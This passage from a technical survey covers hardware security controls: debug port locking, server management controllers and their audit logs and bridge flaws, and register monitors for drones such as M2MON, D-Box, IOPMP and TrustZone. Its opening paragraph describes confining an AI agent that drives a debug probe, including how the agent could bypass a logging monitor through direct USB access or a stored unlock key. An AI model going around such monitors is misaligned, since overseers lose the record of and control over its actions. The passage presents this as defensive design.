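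A developer can get a better record by putting a small program between the agent and the probe. This program would log each address and value, send a copy to another machine, and refuse writes to the registers that control motors. The agent could bypass the program if it had another way to reach the probe, so the operating system must deny the agent direct access to the USB device. The developer should also keep the agent from using a debug unlock key stored on the same PC, because the agent could use it to answer a chip's authentication challenge.

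### Leaving a way in

Manufacturers have good reasons to keep some form of debug access after a product is sold. Arm's list of uses includes extracting logs and recovering devices that no longer start. After a drone crashes, the debug port may be the only connection still working, and the contents of working memory disappear when the chip loses power. If the port has been permanently closed, investigators may have to rely on whatever the software stored elsewhere.

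Permanently closing the debug port suits a cheap device that holds valuable secrets, since the owner will probably replace the device if it fails. It also avoids a weakness of authenticated debug, which is that the authenticator and signing keys become part of the trusted computing base. If a manufacturer uses one key for every device, anyone who steals it can open the debug port on all of them. Arm's certificates reduce this risk because a manufacturer can keep the root key offline and give each technician a certificate limited to certain chips and permissions.

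Authenticated access is usually the better choice for a machine that moves things in public. Experience with the RP2350 weakens the case for closing the port permanently, because a well-equipped laboratory may get in anyway while repairers and accident investigators remain locked out. An unlocked port is harder to justify, because it makes repair and inspection easy but also lets anyone who can reach the contacts change the program or the records.

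An inspection is not independent if the inspector needs the manufacturer's signature, because the manufacturer can refuse or delay until the evidence is gone. Arm's scheme allows a chip to trust more than one root key, so a manufacturer could install a second key for a regulator or an accident investigation body. That body could then issue its own certificates, and the chip's fixed permissions could still prevent it from reading the manufacturer's secrets.

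The parties would also have to agree on what an unlock erases. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Hardware Specification* (2025) requires the chip to wipe its secrets when somebody enables debugging. This lets a repairer examine a faulty chip without learning its keys. But if the device encrypted its logs with one of those keys and nobody has a copy of the key, unlocking the port to investigate an accident would make the logs unreadable.

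## Management controllers in servers

Most servers contain a second computer, the *baseboard management controller* (BMC), that can cut power to the main computer, the *host*, or replace the host's firmware over a network. The BMC is a chip on the motherboard with its own processor, firmware and network connection. It gives a remote operator some of the access that a technician gets by connecting a probe to a debug port. According to the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA (2023), BMCs operate separately from the host's operating system and firmware, even when the system is off. They can run while the system is off because the power supply gives them a small standby current whenever the server has mains power.

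### What the controller can do

The open-source project OpenBMC produces firmware for these controllers. Its documentation shows nine kinds of electrical connection between controller and host, though servers vary a good deal. The table lists typical uses of these connections.

| Task | How the controller does it | What the host's operating system can log |
|---|---|---|
| Switch the power | Changes the voltage on the motherboard's power-control lines | An orderly shutdown; nothing about a forced one |
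| Set the fans | Reads temperature sensors and drives the fans, usually with PWM | Usually nothing |
| Open a console | Relays the host's serial port, or acts as its keyboard, mouse and screen | The same as for a person at the keyboard |
| Attach remote media | Presents a file on the operator's computer as a USB drive | A new USB drive |
| Replace firmware | Writes to the memory chip that holds the host's firmware | At most, a new version number at the next start |

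An operator can combine the controller's functions, for example by attaching a remote drive, starting the server from it, and then reading or changing files on the host's disks, including its logs. The installed operating system isn't running at the time, so it records nothing. Disk encryption prevents this only if the operator can't get the key.

Operators usually send commands through Redfish, a web interface that the industry body DMTF standardises, or through the older IPMI (Intelligent Platform Management Interface). Programs on the host can also send IPMI commands over a local connection instead of the network.

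### One remote power-off in every log

Suppose an operator forces a server off at 02:14. On a controller that runs OpenBMC, the steps are roughly these:

1. The operator's software connects over HTTPS and logs in. The controller's web server passes the name and password to a program that manages accounts.
2. The software sends a Redfish request to turn the host off immediately.
3. The web server forwards the request over D-Bus, the message system that connects OpenBMC's programs.
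4. The program in charge of host power changes the voltage on a control line, and the host loses power. The controller keeps running.

If the operator requests an orderly shutdown instead, the controller typically imitates a short press of the power button, and the operating system closes its programs before turning the server off.

| Log | What it shows | Who gave the order? |
|---|---|---|
| Host's operating system | Forced: the entries stop. Orderly: a shutdown, perhaps with a button press | Not shown |
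| Controller's event log | A change of power state, if the firmware logs it | Usually not shown |
| Controller's audit log, if it has one | The request and its result | An account and a source address |
| Management network | An encrypted connection at about that time | The address of a machine |
| Power distribution unit | A fall in the server's power draw | Not shown |
| Central management service, if there is one | The request to the service | The operator's own account, if auditing is on |

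A *power distribution unit* supplies the servers in a rack, and many models measure the power drawn from each outlet. Its log can be used to rule out some explanations for a shutdown, but not to identify the operator. If a server's draw falls from 400 W to 10 W, the host is off but the cable is still plugged in, because the controller still has power. A fall to zero suggests that somebody pulled the cable or switched off the outlet.

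The controller's event log may not identify the account behind an action. According to OpenBMC's *Redfish Event Logging in bmcweb*, the web server builds each entry from a message identifier and a list of arguments. A sample entry from NVIDIA, for the controller on its BlueField DPU, records that a 12 V supply dropped to 6.048 V, below the warning threshold of 10.4 V. The entry has a time, a message and a severity, which is "OK" despite the low voltage, but no field for an account. That doesn't matter for a sensor reading, but an entry for a power-off should identify the account that requested it.

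DMTF's Redfish schema *LogEntry.v1_21_0* includes a link to the resource that caused a log entry. The copy of the Redfish reference on the hosting company Selectel's site also lists an "Originator" field, available since version 1.11, for the entry's source. An auditor has to check whether a given controller fills it in.

Mikhaylov (2019), an OpenBMC developer, wrote in *phosphor-audit* that OpenBMC's logs did not record most changes, which made it hard to find the person responsible for a harmful one. He proposed an audit service that would record the interface, the request, its result, the account and the source. By May 2020 the developers had discussed the design at length, but one of them, Geissler (2020), wrote in *Requirements for security audit logs?* that he was not sure how much of it anyone had implemented. Some commercial controllers keep such a record. For example, Lenovo's *Event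 log resources* lists an audit log separately from the event log.

Even Mikhaylov's audit record would not always contain a user's name. In his example of a power-off that comes from the host, the user field is empty. An investigator would then need the host's logs to find out which program sent the command, but a forced power-off may destroy the last entries before the host writes them to disk.

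In a large data centre, operators often send requests to a central management service that logs in to the controllers for them. If the service uses one account for everybody, each controller's audit log shows only that account, and the operator's name is in the service's log. OpenStack's *API Audit Logging* covers one such service for physical servers, where an administrator has to turn the audit log on and can exclude some types of request from it.

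The investigator should therefore start with the central service's log, or with the controller's audit log if operators connect directly. Either log identifies a person only if operators have personal accounts. The clocks also have to agree, because a controller whose clock is five minutes slow would record the power-off at 02:09, when a different operator may have been logged in.

### The bridges between controller and host

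Many servers use controller chips from ASPEED. These chips contain *bridges*, circuits that turn the host's reads and writes into reads and writes in the controller's own address space. Jeffery, Herrenschmidt, Kerr and colleagues (2019), in *CVE-2019-6260*, explain that ASPEED included the bridges on purpose. Developers use them to recover a controller when its firmware is broken, and a host can use them to operate the hardware of a controller that has no firmware. They reported that two generations of ASPEED chips, as server makers commonly configured them, could let privileged software on the host read and change the controller's memory and firmware without logging in.

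An open bridge puts the host inside the controller's trusted computing base. The controller's passwords and audit log are then only as safe as the software on the host, so an auditor can't treat the host's logs and the controller's logs as independent.

The management controller is part of the host's trusted computing base because it can replace the host's firmware and type on its console. It also appears to the host as PCIe devices, such as a simple graphics card, and may have a DMA engine that can reach the host's memory. An IOMMU can limit that DMA, but it doesn't protect the chip that stores the host's firmware.

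This matters most when different parties control the host and the management controller. Some cloud companies rent out whole servers, giving the customer full control of the host but keeping control of the controller. If a customer alters the controller's firmware through a bridge from the host, the next customer may receive a server that the previous one can still control. Jeffery and colleagues mention this kind of rental.

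Controllers have had serious flaws on the network side too. In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC controller firmware that let remote attackers bypass the login. On 25 June CISA (2025) added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. It was the first BMC flaw in the catalogue, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*. NIST's *CVE-2024-54085* record gives a deadline of 16 July for applying the vendor's remedy, or for discontinuing use of the product if there was none.

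The MegaRAC flaw is unlikely to be an isolated mistake. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that the company's researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in data-centre BMC firmware and developed nine working exploits.

### What each control covers

In June 2023 CISA and the US National Security Agency published guidance on protecting these controllers. The NSA warned in its announcement that attackers could use the firmware to control a critical server remotely while bypassing traditional security tools. According to SecurityWeek's *CISA, NSA Share Guidance on Hardening Baseboard Management Controllers*, the measures include isolating the controllers on their own network, limiting connections to them, updating their firmware and monitoring its integrity.

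#### A separate management network

Isolation prevents most people from reaching the controller's login page, so it also reduces the risk from a flaw like the one in MegaRAC. OpenBMC firmware has no firewall and no support for logging network messages, according to OpenBMC's *Network Security Considerations*, so the network equipment has to provide the isolation. Administrators usually do this with a VLAN, a separate network that they define in the settings of shared switches. IBM's *IPMI best practices* recommends restricting IPMI to such a network and monitoring it for abnormal activity.

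The wiring also needs checking, because a controller may have its own network port, share one with the host, or reach the network only through the host. Supermicro's *BMC Server Management Feature Guide* (2022) warns that unplugging the dedicated port doesn't stop access through a shared one. Industrial Cyber's *CISA, NSA release information sheet to network defenders on protecting BMCs* reports that the agencies' guidance recommends protecting even an unused controller, since someone may activate it.

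A management network doesn't stop commands the host sends over the local connection, or someone who has stolen an operator's password and can use the operator's computer.

#### Disabled bridges

Closing the bridges keeps host software out of the controller's memory. OpenBMC has a patch that does this, but the maintainers of each server platform must opt in, because they know which bridges their hardware depends on. On one bridge, the obvious setting blocks writes but not reads. Blocking both prevents the host from configuring some serial ports and wake-up functions.

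Several bridges are open when the chip first receives power, and some kinds of reset reopen them until the firmware closes them. Inspecting the settings on a running server can miss that interval. IBM wrote a test for open bridges and intended server makers to include it in their routine firmware tests.

The local IPMI connection still works after the bridges are closed, so the host can send the controller ordinary commands. A server maker can limit these commands to an approved list, and OpenBMC supports this.

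#### Signed firmware and an independent root of trust

A *root of trust* is a small component that the rest of a system relies on to check its software. It should be independent of the controller, because altered controller firmware could otherwise approve itself. In May 2018 NIST, the US standards institute, published guidelines (Special Publication 800-193) for protecting a computer's firmware against unauthorised changes, detecting any that occur and recovering from them. The guidelines apply to controller firmware as well as the host's, according to Electronic Design's *Secure Tomorrow's Data Centers with Platform Firmware Resiliency*.

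In a typical design, a separate chip checks the manufacturer's signature on the controller's firmware before letting the controller start. If the signature is invalid, the chip restores a good copy from protected storage.

This check covers altered firmware, including changes made through a bridge, but only when it runs. A controller may run for months between restarts, so the NSA and CISA also advise inspecting firmware on a schedule. Attackers don't need to alter signed firmware that already has a flaw in its login check.

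#### Events sent to another machine

The controller's own log is easy to erase. In Google's version of the OpenBMC web server, any account with permission to configure components can clear the event log remotely. Reynolds (2020), in *Requirements for security audit logs?*, proposed that not even administrators should be able to delete security log entries. Until controllers enforce this, the safest copy of the log is on a machine that the controller's administrators can't change.

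OpenBMC's *Redfish EventService design* describes two ways to send a controller's events to another machine. The controller can push each event to a subscriber over HTTPS, or the other machine can open a connection and receive a stream of events. HPE introduced a Redfish subscription for syslog, a common logging protocol, in version 1.68 of the firmware for its iLO 6 controllers.

In November 2024 a developer extended OpenBMC's event subscriptions to a second type of log and tested them with a retry policy called "TerminateAfterRetries", which ends a subscription after a set number of failed delivery attempts. If the receiver is offline for an evening, it may get nothing afterwards, and its log will look the same as if the server had no events to report. OpenBMC can also send regular heartbeat events, so the receiver can raise an alarm when they stop.

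If the firmware doesn't log which account powered off the server, the remote copy of the log won't include it either. An attacker who controls the firmware can also send false events.

### When the host has failed

Operators can fairly object that they need the controller most when the host has failed, and that an extra login or a blocked connection may then prolong the outage.

These controls restrict who can use the controller without removing any of its functions. A separate network also helps in an emergency, because a controller with its own port stays reachable when the host crashes, while one that reaches the network only through the host can be cut off. Developers wanted the bridges so they could restore broken controller firmware, and an independent root of trust can do that without giving the host access to the firmware.

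The objection is stronger when a control adds something that can fail. Supermicro's *Security Best Practices for managing servers with BMC features enabled in Datacenters* recommends restricting direct access from the internet and having operators log on to a secure management server. That server may go down in the same outage as the hosts, and so may the directory that stores the operators' accounts. A VLAN on the main network's switches fails when those switches fail. A company that can't tolerate these failures needs a second management server elsewhere and, for its most important machines, physically separate switches. It should also keep an emergency account on each controller, with a sealed password and an alert whenever anyone uses the account.

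Logging should not block an emergency command. If the controller can't reach the log receiver, it should still turn off an overheating server, keep the record locally and send it later. Someone could erase the record before the controller sends it, but for most servers that is a smaller risk than failing to cut the power.

Shell access is the hardest case. OpenBMC's security guide says the shell gives operators more privilege than they need but may be necessary for diagnosing problems. Mikhaylov did not think tracking what a user does in the shell was feasible. The company can keep the shell off in normal operation and turn it on to diagnose a particular fault, with operators connecting through a management server that records the session. Investigators could then see what the operator typed and what appeared on the screen, but not necessarily everything a script did in the background.

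## M2MON: checking every register access in a drone

A small drone usually has no hypervisor or management controller. Its flight software runs on one chip, often with full privileges, so a fault in any part of it can cause a write to the motors' registers. M2MON, which Khan and colleagues presented at USENIX Security in 2021, is a *microkernel*, a very small kernel that does only one or a few jobs. It takes over the chip's privileged mode and checks the accesses that all other software makes to devices, including writes to the motors' registers.

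The test drone was a 3DR IRIS+. Its flight controller runs ArduPilot, an open-source flight program, on a real-time operating system called NuttX.

### Taking the privileged mode from the operating system

The chip has a *memory protection unit* (MPU) instead of page tables. The MPU blocks or allows access to a short list of address ranges, called regions. Arm designs of this generation usually support eight regions. According to *D-Box* (Mera, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a region's size must be a power of two and at least 32 bytes. Even the smallest region therefore covers eight four-byte registers, and eight regions are far too few to give each register its own permission.

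M2MON avoids this limit by using the MPU only for a blanket ban. Arm's design confines device registers to two large ranges of addresses, and M2MON forbids both to unprivileged code, including the addresses that no device uses. NuttX and ArduPilot then run in the unprivileged mode. If the drone had a servo like the one on the camera mount, a command to centre it would take these steps:

1. The driver makes a system call with the register's address and the value 1,500.
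2. The core switches to the privileged mode and runs M2MON, which looks up the address in a table of rules.
3. If the table has a rule for that address, M2MON runs it. The rule receives the value, the size of the access and whether it is a read or a write.
4. Unless the rule refuses, M2MON writes 1,500 to the register and returns to the driver.

The MPU blocks direct stores to the register, and only privileged code can change the MPU's settings. Because the rule receives the value, an owner could also enforce a limit, such as the compare value of 1,800 suggested for the camera mount.

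Making a call for every register access takes time, so Khan and colleagues combined some common sequences into single calls. Drivers often read a register, change one bit and write the result back, and M2MON does all of this in one call. It also sends a whole message to a sensor on an external bus in one call, instead of using several calls to send it byte by byte.

M2MON keeps the check outside NuttX, although putting it inside would have been simpler. Inside NuttX, the check would have shared the privileged mode with NuttX and the applications, and a bug in any of them could have disabled it, which the requirements for a reference monitor rule out.

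### Interrupt handlers in a sandbox

An *interrupt handler* is a short routine that the core runs when a device signals that it needs attention. Handlers access registers often and must finish quickly. Running them in the unprivileged mode would add two mode switches to each register access, so Khan and colleagues left them in the privileged mode, where the MPU's ban does not apply.

The handlers come from NuttX and may contain bugs. Khan and colleagues therefore extended the GCC compiler to build a sandbox into the handlers' code, a method known as *software fault isolation*. The compiler makes three kinds of change:

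- **Register accesses.** Device registers on these chips have fixed addresses, which programmers write into the source code. The compiler traces those addresses to the instructions that use them, and replaces each access with a call to M2MON.
- **Memory accesses.** M2MON's data is in one of the chip's two memories and the handlers' data is in the other, and a single bit of the address distinguishes them. The compiler inserts an instruction that clears this bit before each access through a pointer, so the handler cannot reach M2MON's data even if the pointer is wrong.
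- **Jumps.** A handler may not jump to an address that it computes as it runs. The compiler replaces such a jump with a choice from a fixed list of destinations. It also makes handlers keep their return addresses in M2MON's part of memory, where they can't overwrite them by accident.

M2MON sandboxes only the interrupt handlers. The researchers could have used the same method on all the software and left everything privileged, but each indirect reference, an access through a pointer, needs an extra instruction. The whole system has 21,836 of these references, and the interrupt handlers have 48. The sandbox increased the size of the handlers' code by about 30% and the size of the complete program by only 0.04%.

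### Rules learned from logged flights

Throughout a flight, ArduPilot repeats a loop in which it reads the sensors, calculates and writes to the motors, using the same few registers of each device each time. Khan and colleagues used this regularity to produce rules automatically. M2MON first logs each register access with a timestamp during normal operation. Scripts extract the patterns from the log, and a small compiler turns them into C code, which becomes part of M2MON. The resulting rules, which they call a firewall, are of three types.

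| Rule type | What it checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted addresses | Whether software may use this register at all | A timer setting that the system writes only at start-up |
| Order of accesses | Whether this command may follow the last one | A barometer reading, which must follow a measurement |
| Frequency | How often accesses occur | Messages from the GPS receiver |

The barometer needs 10 ms to complete a measurement, and a read command that arrives too early spoils the measurement. The rule therefore stores the last command and uses it to check the next one. After a measurement command it allows only a read, and after a read it allows only a new measurement or a reset.

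The generated code for this rule contains a mistake in the paper. After a read, it raises the alarm if the next command is not a measurement *or* is not a reset. Every command meets that condition, so the rule would raise the alarm in each normal cycle. The intended word was presumably "and", since the drone could hardly have flown with the printed version. The mistake shows that people have to review learned rules as carefully as the gate that runs them.

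For the GPS receiver, the rule counts one kind of message. In five hours of logging, Khan and colleagues found at most eight of these messages in any three minutes. In their attack tests, the count was at least 10. Five hours contain only a hundred separate three-minute periods, however. If none of a hundred periods exceeds the limit, the true rate could still be as high as about 3% (at the usual 95% confidence, and treating the periods as independent). A 15-minute flight contains five such periods:

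- chance of no false alarm, at worst: 0.97⁵ = 86%
- chance of at least one: 14%

The real figure is probably much lower, but confirming that would take far more logging. The paper doesn't report a false alarm rate.

An owner can also add simple rules through a command line while the system runs. One command blocks a register, and another limits how often software may access it. M2MON assumes that the connection to this command line is secure.

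### A fail-safe first, then the parachute

M2MON refuses any access to an address that a rule forbids, and the flight continues. If a rule detects a problem with a sensor or the radio, the drone can no longer rely on that device, so refusing the access is not enough and M2MON responds in two steps.

In the first step, M2MON triggers the fail-safe that ArduPilot already has for the loss of that device. If the radio fails, for example, the drone flies back to its starting point without radio commands. ArduPilot is outside the trusted computing base, so M2MON continues to check the accesses. It treats a persistent problem as a failure by ArduPilot to respond and takes the second step, releasing a parachute. The parachute code is inside M2MON and does not depend on NuttX or ArduPilot. It generates a 2 ms pulse, the trigger signal for a commercial parachute unit. Khan and colleagues checked the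 signal with an oscilloscope but did not test a parachute.

For a radio problem, it is doubtful that further alarms mean the first step failed. Unwanted signals may continue to reach the receiver and trigger the frequency rule while the drone is flying home as it should. M2MON could then release the parachute over a road even though the first step had worked. For the GPS rule, M2MON goes straight to the parachute, so the unknown rate of false alarms is more serious.

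### The attacks and the delay

Khan and colleagues report that M2MON defended the drone against eight types of attack. Address rules caught four, frequency rules caught two, and an order rule caught one. The eighth attack, false sensor readings, is handled by a Kalman filter, which the researchers moved from NuttX into M2MON. The filter combines several sensors with a prediction from earlier readings, so that one bad sensor has less influence. The researchers cite earlier studies as evidence that the filter works against such attacks but did not test it against them, so their own experiments support seven of the eight defenses.

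The table shows how much longer ArduPilot's tasks took, on average over 100 runs, and how much code runs in privileged mode.

| Configuration | Longer running time | Lines of code | Memory for its data |
|---|---|---|---|
| NuttX, unmodified | – | 3,114,206 | – |
| M2MON alone | 8.85% | 3,422 | 2,560 bytes |
| M2MON with the Kalman filter | 10.25% | 4,027 | About 3,584 bytes |
| M2MON with the firewall | 16.59% | 3,775 | 18,976 bytes |

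The code is about 900 times smaller, and one person could read its 3,422 lines in a few days. That count excludes board-specific code and the compiler, although a compiler error could break the sandbox's isolation. A lookup table with 4,096 four-byte entries takes up most of the firewall's memory.

A single register access through M2MON takes 28 µs, including 24 µs to find the address in the table. An external bus has few devices, so M2MON can find the rule for each one directly, and a message over that bus takes only 13 µs. Speeding up the register lookup would therefore save more time than simplifying the rules.

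The 28 µs figure doesn't fit another number in the paper, which gives the task that controls the throttle a deadline of 8 µs and a period of 75 µs. No task could make even one checked access in 8 µs. The same paragraph says that deadlines range from 50 to 550 µs, so the 8 is probably a mistake. ArduPilot's *Scheduling Code to Run Intermittently* explains the likely source. In ArduPilot's list of tasks, the first number after a task's name sets how often it runs, in units of 2.5 ms, and the second is the time it should take in microseconds. A forum post, *Streamlined scheduler statistics*, gives the throttle task a maximum time of 75. On this reading, the two numbers are in the wrong order:

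- interval between runs: 8 × 2.5 ms = 20 ms
- time allowed for each run: 75 µs
- two checked register accesses: 2 × 28 µs = 56 µs
- three: 3 × 28 µs = 84 µs, which is too long

The throttle task has time for at most two separate register accesses, even if it does no calculation. In the tests, it stayed within its time limit, as did every other task except one that was also late without M2MON. But these results are averages, so they don't rule out an occasional late run, which ArduPilot tolerates.

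The delay stayed constant up to 64 rules and then rose steeply, and one task began to miss its deadline at about 80 rules. The firewall in the tests used fewer than 20.

### What the rules leave open

M2MON does not enforce its rules while the drone starts up, because the system accesses so many registers then that checking them delayed the start considerably. Khan and colleagues argue that this is safe because a remote attacker can't change the start-up settings without physical access to the chip's permanent memory. Their argument does not cover a faulty or compromised peripheral, which may already be running while the main chip starts. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation also applies during start-up.

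The firewall also lists only registers that attackers are known to misuse and permits access to the rest. When a write to an unlisted register reaches M2MON, it finds no matching rule and carries out the write. Khan and colleagues define the first rule type differently, as a list of all the registers a device needs in normal operation, which would let M2MON refuse everything else. They acknowledge that a list of permitted registers would also stop attacks nobody has thought of, but it would take more memory and time. The present table might not cope with such a list, given the steep rise beyond 64 rules.

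Rules about access frequency are less certain than rules about addresses. For the radio, M2MON averages the time between ten accesses and raises an alarm if the average falls below 200 ms. M2MON caught all interference longer than three seconds but missed interference shorter than two seconds because the average changed too little. Two seconds of wrong commands can seriously affect a drone near the ground.

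Learned rules also depend on what happened during logging. Khan and colleagues triggered every ArduPilot flight mode and fail-safe mode (15 and 4, respectively, in the version they cite) and found the same patterns in nearly all of them. Unusual but legitimate behaviour that did not occur in those runs would look like an attack.

The compiler that builds the sandbox processes one source file at a time. If a handler uses a register address defined in another file, the compiler can't recognise the address and leaves the access unchecked. Khan and colleagues found no such case in ArduPilot, but they suggest running the analysis when the compiler joins the files into one program. Until someone does that, anyone who adapts M2MON to other software should search for these addresses by hand.

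M2MON is not designed to stop a malicious flight program. If ArduPilot writes a permitted value to a permitted register at the usual time, M2MON carries out the write, even if the drone crashes as a result. Other projects intervene earlier in an attack. *RVDebloater* (2026) reduces the firmware available in each mode of a robotic vehicle, so that an attacker has less faulty code to exploit. The average slowdown is 3.9%. In *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks*, Amorim, Taylor and colleagues (2025) combine isolated software with runtime monitoring. They also secure MAVLink, a common protocol for messages between drones and ground stations. Their design is meant to withstand an attacker who controls a ground station and part of the drone's software.

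### Transfers that the protection unit does not check

An MPU checks only accesses made by the processor core. Most microcontrollers also have a DMA controller, which on the chips that Mera and colleagues describe can read and write any memory or device register regardless of the MPU's settings. The IRIS+ software evidently uses DMA, because one of the example interrupt handlers that Khan and colleagues print belongs to the DMA controller.

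Software starts a transfer by giving the controller a *transfer descriptor*, which contains the source, destination and size. If the descriptor is in the controller's own registers, the core has to write it there, and M2MON can check those writes. It can't check the transfer itself, so if a program used DMA to sweep the camera mount through 1,000 positions, one for each 20 ms pulse, M2MON's log would contain a few writes to the DMA controller and then no entries for the 20 seconds the servo was moving.

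On some chips the descriptor is in ordinary memory, where software can change it without accessing a device register, so M2MON has even less to check. A transfer might also be able to overwrite M2MON's own rules, depending on how the chip connects the memory that holds them.

An owner can still reduce the risk without modifying M2MON. Where the descriptor is in registers, a rule could block any transfer whose destination is a motor's timer. A rule that limits each program to its own memory would be harder, because M2MON would need a record of which memory belongs to which program. NuttX manages that allocation, but M2MON's design treats NuttX as untrusted.

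### D-Box: checking the request

D-Box, which Mera and colleagues built on the FreeRTOS operating system, does limit transfers in this way, but it has to trust the kernel. Ordinary programs, called tasks, lose access to the DMA controller. A privileged *DMA task* sets up transfers on their behalf:

1. A task asks for a transfer and names the device, the direction and the memory buffer.
2. The DMA task checks that the whole buffer is in memory that the MPU allows the requesting task to use.
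3. It checks that the task holds a *capability* for the device. This is a fixed entry that names one device and states whether the task may read it, write to it or both.
4. If both checks succeed, the DMA task programs the controller. Otherwise it refuses and notifies the requesting task.
5. When the transfer ends, the controller's interrupt handler notifies only the task that asked for it.

The capability can also identify a device outside the chip. Several sensors often share one external bus, and the DMA controller cannot distinguish between them, so D-Box selects the sensor specified by the capability.

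The checks took 657 processor cycles on average, or about 20 µs on the 32 MHz test chip. M2MON takes about as long for one register access, but D-Box adds this time only once per transfer. The added time can exceed the transfer time for a single byte, but it was below 10% on average for 25 bytes or more. Across the tests, D-Box used two percentage points more of the processor's time than unprotected DMA. Mera and colleagues also measured 18% lower power consumption with D-Box, but they attribute this to an inefficient driver library in the version they compared it with.

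Mera and colleagues tried D-Box on the control software of an injection-moulding machine, adapted to run on a development board. Every 10 ms, the software reads a motor's speed and a temperature, calculates a correction and updates the motor's PWM signal. It also communicates with a supervising computer over Modbus, an industrial protocol. They put the Modbus code in one task and the motor control in another, and gave the Modbus task DMA access only to its serial port. The control loop still ran every 10 ms, and an attacker who took over the Modbus task could no longer reach the motor's timer. But the supervising computer sets the motor's speed over Modbus, so the attacker could presumably still request a wrong speed, and the motor-control task would need its own limits to reject it.

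D-Box checks the request but leaves the controller itself unrestricted, so a mistake in the DMA task can still send data anywhere. An engineer also has to study each chip by hand, because DMA controllers differ and other parts of a chip, such as USB and graphics units, may have their own DMA. *Formally Verified Isolation of DMA* (Haglund and Guanciale, 2022) gives such software checks a more rigorous basis. It covers a study of more than 20 DMA controllers and presents computer-checkable mathematical proofs that a controller stays within its permitted memory without an IOMMU.

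### A checker on the bus

The more complete remedy is hardware that checks the transfer itself. RISC-V, an open processor design, has a draft standard for this called *IOPMP* (input/output physical memory protection). The charter of the IOPMP Task Group gives the reason for it, which is that a compromised operating system could otherwise use DMA to reach anything. Cunha, Martins and colleagues (2026), in *System-Level Isolation for Mixed-Criticality RISC-V SoCs*, built a working version and describe how it decides:

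1. Each request on the bus arrives with a number that identifies the bus master.
2. The checker looks up which *memory domains* that bus master may use. A domain is a group of address ranges with their permissions.
3. It compares the request's address and direction with the ranges in the first domain, and then in the next, until it finds a match.
4. If it finds one that permits the access, the request goes through. Otherwise the checker returns an error, or discards the data.

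In their tests with a DMA engine, this added three clock cycles if the match was in the first domain and one more for each further domain, for a total of ten cycles for the eighth. At 100 MHz, ten cycles take 0.1 µs, less than 1/200 of M2MON's 28 µs. But IOPMP checks only the address and direction, whereas M2MON can also check the value, order and timing.

The draft standard leaves it to each chip's designer to decide how bus masters get their numbers. Because the numbers identify hardware, not programs, IOPMP applies the same permissions to two tasks that use the same DMA controller. A chip with IOPMP would still need something like D-Box to keep the tasks apart. Cunha and colleagues compare IOPMP with RISC-V Worlds, another proposal, in which software can have its own identity. Their checker for Worlds added a constant two cycles.

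The IOPMP specification is not finished. According to RISC-V International's *RISC-V Vote Status*, the organisation's technical committee voted 22 to 1 at the start of July 2026 to extend the working group by a year. As of late August, the list of this year's votes included none to approve the specification.

Builders who need to check DMA can today choose a microcontroller with its manufacturer's own checker. Cunha and colleagues list products from Renesas, STMicroelectronics, Nordic, Microchip, NXP and Infineon. Many of them distinguish only two groups of bus masters, but one Infineon family distinguishes up to 80. These checkers differ so much that settings for one don't work on another. Khan and colleagues ruled out TrustZone, Arm's secure processor mode, for a similar reason: most of the vendors they surveyed did not extend it to the bus.

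With such a chip, a drone builder could bar the DMA controller from the motors' timers. As long as the debug port is locked, only the core could then reach the timers, and a monitor like M2MON could check every command. If the drone sends its motor commands by DMA, the builder can't bar the controller. The monitor would instead have to check a protected copy of each batch of values and have the controller send that copy.

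## Checks in the processor's secure mode: RT-TEE, SCATE and Ditio

On chips with the necessary hardware, Arm's *TrustZone* can stop the ordinary operating system from writing to a motor's timer, even if an attacker controls that operating system. A TrustZone processor is always in either a secure or a non-secure state. The ordinary operating system and its applications run in the non-secure state, and a small amount of trusted code runs in the secure state. Each request on the bus carries a secure or non-secure mark. The mark is a single bit, as Nasahl, Werner and colleagues (2020) note in *HECTOR-V*, so it can separate bus masters into only two groups.

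Suppose the builder of the camera mount assigns the servo's timer to the secure side. A command to centre the camera then takes three steps:

1. Linux, in the non-secure state, asks the trusted code to set the timer to 1,500. On larger Arm processors, a special instruction switches to the secure state. Microcontrollers have fixed entry points instead.
2. The trusted code checks the value against its limit, for example 1,800.
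3. The trusted code stores 1,500 to the timer. The request carries the secure mark, so the hardware lets it through.

If Linux tries to store 2,000 directly, the request carries the non-secure mark and the hardware blocks it, even if the software making the request has root access. The hardware also blocks requests from a DMA controller on the non-secure side, provided the chip marks them as non-secure.

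According to *CyFence* (2025), a design for protecting control systems, TrustZone only isolates the two states from each other. It does not check the value, so the trusted code has to enforce any limit on the servo's angle.

### What the chip maker has to fit

TrustZone can protect a device only if the chip has a controller that can assign the device to the secure side. *MATEE* (2026) reports that larger Arm chips have one controller for memory and another for devices. *MicroHasTEE* (2026) explains that on STMicroelectronics' STM32 microcontrollers, each supported device has one bit in a security register, and only secure software can change that bit. The secure side can also use devices marked non-secure.

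Some devices have no such bit. Both sides can always reach these "non-securable" peripherals, and TrustZone cannot protect them, according to *Provable Execution in Real-Time Embedded Systems* (2025). If the servo's timer is one of them, Linux can bypass the trusted code and write to the timer directly. The manufacturer also fixes part of the split between secure and non-secure addresses, according to *Efficient Control Flow Attestation by Speculating on Control Flow Path Representations* (2025). Such gaps led M2MON's developers to rule out TrustZone.

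Reserving the timer may not be enough. If its output pin stays on the non-secure side, Linux may be able to disconnect the pin from the timer and drive it another way. Some STM32 ports have a security bit for each of up to 16 pins, so a builder can reserve the servo's pin and leave a status light on the same port to Linux. The timer's clock also affects the signal, since at half the intended clock speed, 1,500 ticks last 3 ms instead of 1.5 ms. An engineer therefore has to list every part of the chip that can affect the motor and check that each can be assigned to the secure side. *MicroHasTEE* encodes device ownership in a Haskell program's types, which should let the compiler catch some mistakes in assigning devices.

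Existing software can run almost unchanged if the secure side handles the fault that a blocked write causes. In *TRUST.IO*, Spensky, Machiry and colleagues (2020) built a fault handler that identifies the register and value the program tried to write. The handler then sends a cryptographic challenge to the phone or server that should have issued the command, and carries out the write only if the reply is correct. An attacker who controls the device's software can still block commands, but cannot move a motor without the phone or server.

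### RT-TEE: guaranteeing time as well as access

Even correct commands can crash a drone if they arrive late. Many secure-side systems run only when the ordinary operating system calls them, so an attacker who controls Linux can keep them from running by not calling them. On microcontrollers, both sides share one core and its interrupts, and the non-secure side may interrupt secure code, according to *SMARM+* (2026). The secure code can prevent this by turning interrupts off.

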